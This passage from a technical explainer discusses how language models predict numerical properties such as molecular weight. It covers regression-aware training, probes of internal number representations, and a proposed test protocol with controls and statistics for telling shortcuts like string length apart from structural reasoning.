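The researchers compared RAFT with three other approaches on Gemma-2 models. The figures are root mean squared errors, an average that gives extra weight to large errors:

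| Task | Model size | Token loss, most likely number | Token loss, averaged number | Separate numerical output, squared error | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings, personal care | 2B | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Star ratings, personal care | 9B | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Star ratings, music | 2B | 1.16 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Star ratings, music | 9B | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
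| Sentence similarity | 2B | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Sentence similarity | 9B | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Most of the improvement comes from training on squared error, because a separate numerical output trained that way does almost as well as RAFT. Ratings also suit these methods, because two people can write much the same review and give different stars, so the best prediction is often an average that no single digit expresses, whereas molecular weight has one correct value. But RAFT also helped on an exact target, cutting the error from 0.018 to 0.005 on one of the functions that Vacareanu and colleagues invented. No target value in the table is above 5, so these tasks provide no evidence about writing a nine-digit squared weight.

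Transforming the target affects RAFT's loss and token loss differently. An affine map multiplies RAFT's loss by a constant and leaves the best rule unchanged. Squaring the molecular weights would make training concentrate on heavy molecules, because an error of one unit in the weight would add about 38 times as much to the loss for morphine as for ethanol. With token loss, even an affine map can make a difference, because it changes the digits that the model has to learn.

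Neither objective discourages a shortcut that works on all the training data. The planted cues gave the exact answer in training, so a model that copied them would have had no loss left to reduce.

### Remainders inside a network

Measurements of internal activity can show which quantities a model has available when it answers. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read one quantity from the activity. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, probed Llama-3.2-1B after training it on addition. They looked for remainders after division by 10, which are simply last digits, at the point where the model is about to write the sum a + b. They compared ordinary training with a version that added numerical information to the input and trained the model to represent features such as carries:

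| | Ordinary training | With extra numerical training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds the last digit of a | 87.0% | 99.6% |
| Probe finds the last digit of b | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Probe finds the last digit of a + b | 12.7% | 84.8% |
| Correct sums, up to 15 digits (as in training) | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| Correct sums, 16–17 digits | 0.1% | 26.7% |
| Correct sums, 18–19 digits | 0.0% | 0.1% |

After ordinary training, the probe detects the last digit of the sum barely more often than the 10% expected from guessing, yet the model gets most sums of familiar length right. The probe may be missing information that is there in another form. Reading off the last digits of a and b separately and adding them would give the last digit of the sum about 85% of the time. The probe may also read too early for some sums. The numbers being added were below 1,000, so about half of the sums had four digits. Llama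 writes numbers in groups of up to three digits, so it could work out the last digit of these sums one step later.

Extra training made the last digit of the sum readable, but the model still failed on slightly longer numbers. Barman and colleagues conclude that better internal access to numerical information isn't enough for reliable addition. They add that the test mixes two difficulties, representing longer numbers and applying the rule to them.

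A molecular weight is also a sum, so the result is relevant to the remainder task described earlier. A model that has to answer immediately may have the atom counts available internally but not the last digit of the weight. It could then predict ordinary weights well and still fail on remainders, even if it isn't using a shortcut. Letting the model write out the weight first would remove this problem.

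### When a probe for one quantity reads another

A successful probe may also be reading a different quantity from the one it was trained to predict. In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on four Llama and Qwen models to read facts about people and places, such as birth years and populations. They then tested each probe on the other facts. A probe trained on the year when people started work predicted their birth years better than a probe trained on birth years did. Some of these cross-predictions were stronger than the correlations between the facts themselves. The models apparently store different numerical attributes along partly shared internal directions.

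The same thing could easily happen with molecules, because weight and string length are so closely related. Takagi and colleagues separate related attributes with a partial correlation, which removes the part that a third quantity explains. For a probe reading p, weight w and length L, it is

r(p, w | L) = [ r(p, w) − r(p, L) × r(w, L) ] / √{ [1 − r(p, L)²] × [1 − r(w, L)²] }

Suppose a probe for molecular weight produces readings that correlate with weight at 0.90. If the readings correlate with length at 0.95, and length correlates with weight at 0.95, the partial correlation between the readings and weight, controlling for length, is −0.03. The probe would be measuring length, or something very close to it, and nothing further about weight.

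Numbers elsewhere in the prompt also affected the models. Takagi and colleagues put solved questions about other people or places before the one they wanted answered. The models' answers shifted towards the average value in those examples, even after the researchers controlled for the correct answer. The effect was stronger with more examples and weaker in the larger models. With eight examples, the internal readings shifted too. In a prompt full of squared weights, this effect might help by moving answers into the right range, but it could also make predictions for light molecules too high.

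### What a model contains and what it uses

None of these probes shows that the model uses the quantity they read. Yuchi and colleagues, for example, could tell from models' internal activity which of two numbers was larger, even though the models' answers were often wrong. Showing that a model uses a quantity requires changing that quantity, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the prediction changes.

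Lyu and colleagues made that change in the input by replacing the visible measurements in a record with those from another record, then asking for the same hidden value. Accuracy averaged over three datasets fell from 46.3% to 19.3% for the model with shuffled training, so it was clearly using the visible measurements. For the original model, accuracy fell only from 14.2% to 8.4%.

Researchers can also edit a model's internal activity directly. Takagi and colleagues cite earlier work by Heinzerling and Inui, in which editing the direction for one numerical attribute also changed the model's answers about others. This suggests that the directions influence answers, but it also makes the edits hard to interpret. An edit meant to change a model's internal count of tokens might change its representation of size in general.

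None of these studies locates a token-count signal that drives a numerical prediction. The even-or-odd experiment by Yang and colleagues comes closest, but they inferred the cue from the model's answers and did not trace it inside the network. To show that a model uses token counts to predict molecular weight, researchers would have to find an internal signal that tracks the number of tokens rather than the number of atoms. They would then have to change that signal while keeping the molecule the same, and show that the predicted weight moved by about as much as a length-based rule implies.

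## Designing a test that separates shortcuts from structural reasoning

Most researchers cannot edit the internal activity of a commercial model, but they control everything in the prompt. The protocol below uses a hypothetical dataset and varies the prompt to separately test each rival explanation for a drop in performance on transformed targets. It builds on *Evaluating In-Context Learning in Large Language Models for Molecular Property Regression*, which transformed the targets. The protocol also breaks the cue in the input and adds a control for each rival cause.

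### The molecules and the targets

The test could use 1,600 molecules that a program has newly assembled, so that their weights are unlikely to appear in training text. These weights should be spread evenly from 100 to 500. Of the molecules, 600 would be for testing and 1,000 would form a pool of examples. A separate set of 100 well-known molecules, such as morphine, would test recall.

Every test molecule appears in two spellings, in separate prompts. The padded spelling writes out the single bonds that SMILES normally omits, so heptane changes from CCCCCCC to C-C-C-C-C-C-C. The molecule is the same, but the string has 13 characters instead of 7. Because the examples always use the ordinary spelling, a model that fitted a line to string length would predict 184.37, the weight of a 13-carbon chain, for padded heptane. The correct answer is 100.21. The researcher should check that the padding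 adds tokens in the tokenizer of the model under test.

Padding can also cause errors simply because it looks unusual. *MolecularIQ* found that even renumbering the rings lowered accuracy. Ring-renumbered strings therefore make a good control, since they also look unusual but keep the same length. The direction of the errors also helps identify their cause. A length rule produces overestimates that grow with the number of added characters, but there is no particular reason to expect that pattern if the model is misreading the string.

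A regression on character counts would pass the padding test, because the hyphen never occurs in the examples and so gets no coefficient. The protocol can detect such a regression if it is repeated with a property that depends on how the atoms are connected. Polar surface area, roughly the surface area contributed by a molecule's oxygen and nitrogen atoms, is a good choice because RDKit can compute it from the structure. 1-Butanol and diethyl ether, the earlier pair with matching characters, have polar surface areas of 20.23 and 9.23 square ångströms.

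For molecular weight, the protocol uses four targets:

| Target | Function | Value for morphine | What the function disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | w | 285.34 | Nothing |
| Affine | 2w + 10 | 580.68 | Remembered values |
| Monotone nonlinear | w²/100 | 814.19 | Remembered values and straight-line rules |
| Non-monotone | Remainder of w after division by 10 | 5.34 | Remembered values, straight-line rules and rough estimates |

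Dividing the square by 100 and rounding to two decimals keeps the answer about as long as an ordinary weight, so it isn't much harder to write. Four targets and two spellings make eight conditions. Running each one with and without a statement of the function doubles that to 16, for a total of 9,600 predictions per model.

### A control for each rival cause

Stating the function in the prompt removes the need to infer it. If the model's score then recovers, at least part of its difficulty was working out how the researcher had transformed the numbers.

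A model may still fail because it can't do the arithmetic. A separate test can check this by leaving out the molecules and giving the model 60 pairs of numbers, such as (285.34, 814.19), then a new number to transform. If the prompt states the function, the test measures whether the model can calculate the answer and write it out. If the prompt omits the function, the test measures whether the model can infer it when given exact molecular weights.

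In the opposite control, the model predicts only the ordinary weight, and a program applies the function. If these results are much better than the model's own transformed answers, the model can produce the weight but doesn't convert it to the requested number.

Some failures may come from trouble reading SMILES. Raja and colleagues also tested a format called CML, which lists every atom and bond explicitly. On one task, which involved counting the atoms that take part in hydrogen bonds, CML raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-4B from 30% to 79% and that of GPT-5.4 Mini from 81% to 98%. If switching to CML also raises a model's scores on transformed weights, the model was having trouble reading the SMILES string.

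Cue-only and structure-based baselines should get the same examples as the language model on every version of the task. Useful baselines include regressions on length, on character counts and on atom counts, and a random forest that receives structural fragments. Another should copy the value of the example with the most similar string. *What a Scientific Language Model Knows and Doesn't Know about Chemistry* (Zhao, Edwards and Ji, 2023) reports that Galactica, a small scientific model, repeated a value from its five examples in 82% of cases when asked for molecular weights. Current models are far stronger and probably don't copy so crudely, but this baseline takes almost no compute to run.

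Zhao and colleagues also ran a test worth repeating, in which they replaced the example values with random numbers. A model that still predicts the true weights must be relying on what it learned in training. Galactica's typical error rose from 126 to 244, as expected of a model that copies the example values. Its error was lowest, at 96, when it was given no examples.

The number of examples should vary too, for instance 0, 15, 60, 250 and 1,000. A model that is told the function but given no examples can rely only on its training. A score that climbs steadily as examples are added suggests that the model is learning the function from them. Intermediate sizes are necessary because Busch and colleagues found that 60 examples often gave worse results than none.

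Finally, the protocol needs a change that should not affect the error, such as reversing the order of the examples or renaming "value" as "measurement", because Liu and colleagues found that such changes can alter it considerably.

### Scoring answers on different scales

Raw errors on the four targets aren't comparable, so the protocol divides each one by the error of a very simple rule, which always answers with the median of the targets:

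score = 100 × (1 − mean absolute error of the model / mean absolute error of the median rule)

A perfect model scores 100 and the median rule scores 0. If a model is off by 5 units on every weight and the median rule is off by 100 on average, the model scores 95. If a program then squares the model's answers and divides the results by 100, the model's average error grows from 5 to 30, but the median rule's grows from 100 to 600, so the score is still 95. The two scores match exactly only because the weights are evenly spread, and other curved functions can change the score somewhat.

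For the remainder, the median rule predicts 5 and is off by 2.5 on average. A model whose weights are wrong by tens of units in effect picks a remainder at random, which gives an average error of 3.33 and a score of −33. A negative score here can therefore result from guessing alone.

Some transformations also make the task harder for every method, so the baselines must be run on every version. A straight line fitted to perfectly known weights scores only about 83 on the squares, so a language model that falls from 100 to 83 has done no worse than a linear method with perfect information.

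### Bias from transforming predictions back

For the affine target, it is safe to convert answers back to ordinary weights and compare errors there, as Busch and colleagues did for their rescaled values. This is impossible for the remainder, because 40 different weights between 100 and 500 share the remainder 5.34. For curved functions, the conversion is possible but introduces a bias.

Take an extreme case with the logarithm. Suppose a model knows only that a molecule weighs either 100 or 400, with equal probability. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the mean, 250. If the target is the natural logarithm of the weight, the best prediction by the same standard is the average of 4.605 and 5.991, which is 5.298. Converting this back gives

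e^5.298 = 200

so the answer is 20% lower than before, although the model knows exactly the same thing. With squares the bias goes the other way. The average of 100² and 400² is 85,000, and its square root is 292.

*Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models* (2022) traces this effect to Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages and curved functions, and reports similar behaviour for several kinds of forecasting model. The usual remedy depends on the error measure. SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* explains that converting back gives the median of the possible values, which is the best answer for absolute error, while squared error requires the mean. If errors in the logarithm are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then

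mean = e^(σ²/2) × converted prediction

The correction is 0.1% for σ = 0.05, or errors of about 5%, and 13% for σ = 0.5. The bias therefore barely affects a model that adds up atomic masses but can be large for one that relies on a rough cue. A researcher who ignores the bias could mistake its effect for a change in the model's method.

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to compare everything on the transformed scale, for example by squaring ordinary weights before comparing them with squared answers. This isn't perfectly neutral for very uncertain predictions either, since squaring 250 gives 62,500 and not 85,000, but it works for every function, including the remainder.

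### How many molecules, and why to pair them

Busch and colleagues tested 150 molecules in most of their experiments. To estimate the uncertainty, they drew 150 molecules at random from the test set 5,000 times, allowing repeats within each draw, and recalculated the correlation each time. The middle 95% of these correlations typically spanned 0.13 for solubility, 0.27 for atomization energy and 0.30 for lipophilicity. The median span across all configurations was about 0.26.

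Weak correlations are less certain than strong ones. A standard approximation for the standard error of a correlation r from n molecules is

SE(r) ≈ (1 − r²) / √n

With 150 molecules, the 95% interval for r is about 0.27 wide at r = 0.4 and 0.06 wide at r = 0.9. Halving the width takes four times as many molecules, so this protocol uses 600.

An interval 26 points wide extends about 13 points either side of the score. If two scores came from separate sets of molecules, they would have to differ by about 13 × √2, or 18 points, for us to be reasonably confident that the difference was real. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 15-point drop on lipophilicity after rescaling would be too small by that standard.

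Running both conditions on the same molecules gives a more sensitive test, because some molecules are hard in every condition and their difficulty mostly cancels out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this wherever practicable. For two scores A and B whose sampling errors have a correlation of ρ,

SE(A − B) = √[ SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2ρ × SE(A) × SE(B) ]

If ρ is 0.8, the smallest convincing difference falls from 18 points to 8. The researcher can resample molecules as before, but keep both predictions for each molecule together and record the difference between the scores each time. Busch and colleagues used this method to compare Gemini's lipophilicity scores with nothing hidden and with everything hidden. The score dropped by 37 points, with an interval from 25 to 50, so the drop is clearly real, though its size is uncertain.

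Repeating each question also helps, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the smallest detectable difference between typical models on a set of 164 programming problems. It was 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging over repeated answers. Those problems are marked right or wrong, so the gain for numerical predictions may differ. Researchers should average the scores of the repeated answers rather than the answers themselves, because the average of five predictions is a different, usually better, predictor.

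The choice of examples also adds chance variation to the results. *Practically Significant Method Comparison Protocols for Machine Learning* (Ash, Wognum and colleagues, 2025) advises against comparing chemical prediction methods on a single split of the data. It recommends splitting the data into five parts in five different ways, which gives 25 runs, and using the same splits for every method. That may be too many runs for a large language model, but five different draws of examples would be feasible. The paper also separates statistical significance from practical importance. With 600 molecules, a two-point drop can be real and still too small to matter, so the researcher should decide in advance how large a drop would matter.

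With 16 conditions there are 120 pairs, and about six would differ significantly at the usual 5% level even if nothing had any effect. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, argues that such comparisons need paired tests and a correction for the number of comparisons. It is better still to choose a few comparisons in advance, such as ordinary against padded spelling and stated against unstated function.

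Many small effects in the same direction can also be evidence when taken together. The drop at 60 examples appeared in 19 of Busch and colleagues' 27 cases. If each case were an independent coin toss, at least 19 would show a drop only 2.6% of the time. But the cases involve nine related models and three shared datasets, so they are not independent, and the true probability is probably higher.

### Extended reasoning and access to tools

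A study has to report whether the model could reason at length before answering, because this can change the result greatly. When Runcie and colleagues asked for the number of bonds between two atoms in a molecule, o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting was right 89% of the time, while GPT-4o was right 11% of the time without extended reasoning. A model that must answer immediately can't work through the calculation in steps, and may use a rougher rule instead.

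The protocol should test models both when they answer immediately and when they reason first, because the results can differ. If a model fails on remainders when it answers immediately but succeeds after reasoning, the failure reflects only its immediate answers. The study should also report the maximum length allowed for reasoning, since a model that reaches the limit before finishing may guess. The controls are still necessary when the reasoning can be read, because models don't reliably describe their own methods.

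The test is not valid if the model can use tools. *LLM-Guided Dynamic Action Spaces for Synthesizable Molecular Optimization* (2026) describes a system in which a language model can call SMILES2Weight, a program that takes a SMILES string and returns the molecular weight. A model with this tool would get padded strings right as easily as ordinary ones. If it could also run code, it could calculate the weights of all 60 examples, compare them with the targets to find the function, and pass every condition without predicting anything from the text itself.

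If a model can use a chemistry program during the test, a high score shows only that it can use software, even though using the program is often sensible and a chemist would probably prefer it. Runcie and colleagues tested their models without external tools, and Liu and colleagues excluded the case where a model writes or runs code. Other researchers should also exclude tools, report that they did, and check the records for tool calls, because some commercial products run code even when the user hasn't requested it.

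### Reading the results

The table assumes that the models had no tools and that the differences are larger than those from harmless changes to the prompt.

| Pattern of results | Most likely explanation | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Padded strings lead to overestimates that grow with the padding | The model uses length or token count | Very little |
| Padded and ring-renumbered strings both cause errors, in no consistent direction | The model has trouble with unusual spellings | Whether it uses a cue on ordinary strings |
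| Raw weights are accurate for well-known molecules and poor for new ones | Recall | Well-known molecules may also be smaller and simpler |
| Stating the function restores every score, including the remainder | The model couldn't infer the function | Whether it would find the function with more examples |
| Stating the function restores the squares but not the remainder, and the model can transform given numbers | The model's weights are only approximate | Whether they come from character counts or frequent counting errors |
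| The model fails even when it transforms given numbers | Trouble calculating or writing the answer | Whether it also uses a shortcut |
| The model gives accurate weights and transforms given numbers correctly, but can't do both in one answer | Trouble combining the two steps | Whether extended reasoning would help |
| The language model and all baselines decline by similar amounts | The task is harder for every method | Whether they fail for the same reason |
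| All scores are high | The model adds up the atoms and applies the function | Whether it had hidden access to a tool |

The following scores are invented to show how the table works. The language model answers immediately, with 60 examples:

| Invented scores | w | 2w + 10 | w²/100 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spelling, function not stated | 95 | 94 | 61 | −25 |
| Ordinary spelling, function stated | 95 | 95 | 93 | −32 |
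| Padded spelling, function stated | 94 | 94 | 92 | −33 |
| Model gives the weight, program applies the function | 95 | 95 | 95 | −33 |
| Model transforms a given number, function stated | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Baseline: length, ordinary spelling | 80 | 80 | 74 | 0 |
| Baseline: length, padded spelling | −50 | −50 | −47 | 0 |
| Baseline: atom counts | 100 | 100 | 83 | 0 |

In the top row, the model's score falls from 95 on the ordinary weights to 61 on the squares, which could reflect either a shortcut or a failure to infer the function. Stating the function raises the score on the squares to 93. If the paired interval for that 32-point gain ran from 27 to 37, we could be confident that most of the drop came from failing to infer the function.

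The model doesn't seem to use string length either. Padding lowers its score by about a point, which could easily be noise, while the length baseline falls from 80 to −50.

The remainder is more revealing because the model can compute it perfectly from a given number, yet does no better than guessing when it starts from a molecule. A program that computes the remainder from the model's predicted weights also does no better than guessing, so those weights must be slightly wrong for nearly every molecule. If the model had calculated 60% of the weights exactly and made large errors on the rest, its remainder score would be about 47. The scores therefore fit an approximate rule, such as a regression on character counts, better than a correct sum with occasional mistakes.

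The remainder score alone can be misleading. The atom-count baseline predicts the ordinary weights perfectly but scores 0 on the remainder, because it can only fit straight lines and was not given the function. The language model was given the function, so a low score from it can't be explained in the same way.

These scores don't show where the approximate rule came from. If the model also scored about 95 on the ordinary weights with no examples, the rule would have come from training. Testing whether the model takes into account how the atoms are connected would require using the polar surface areas.
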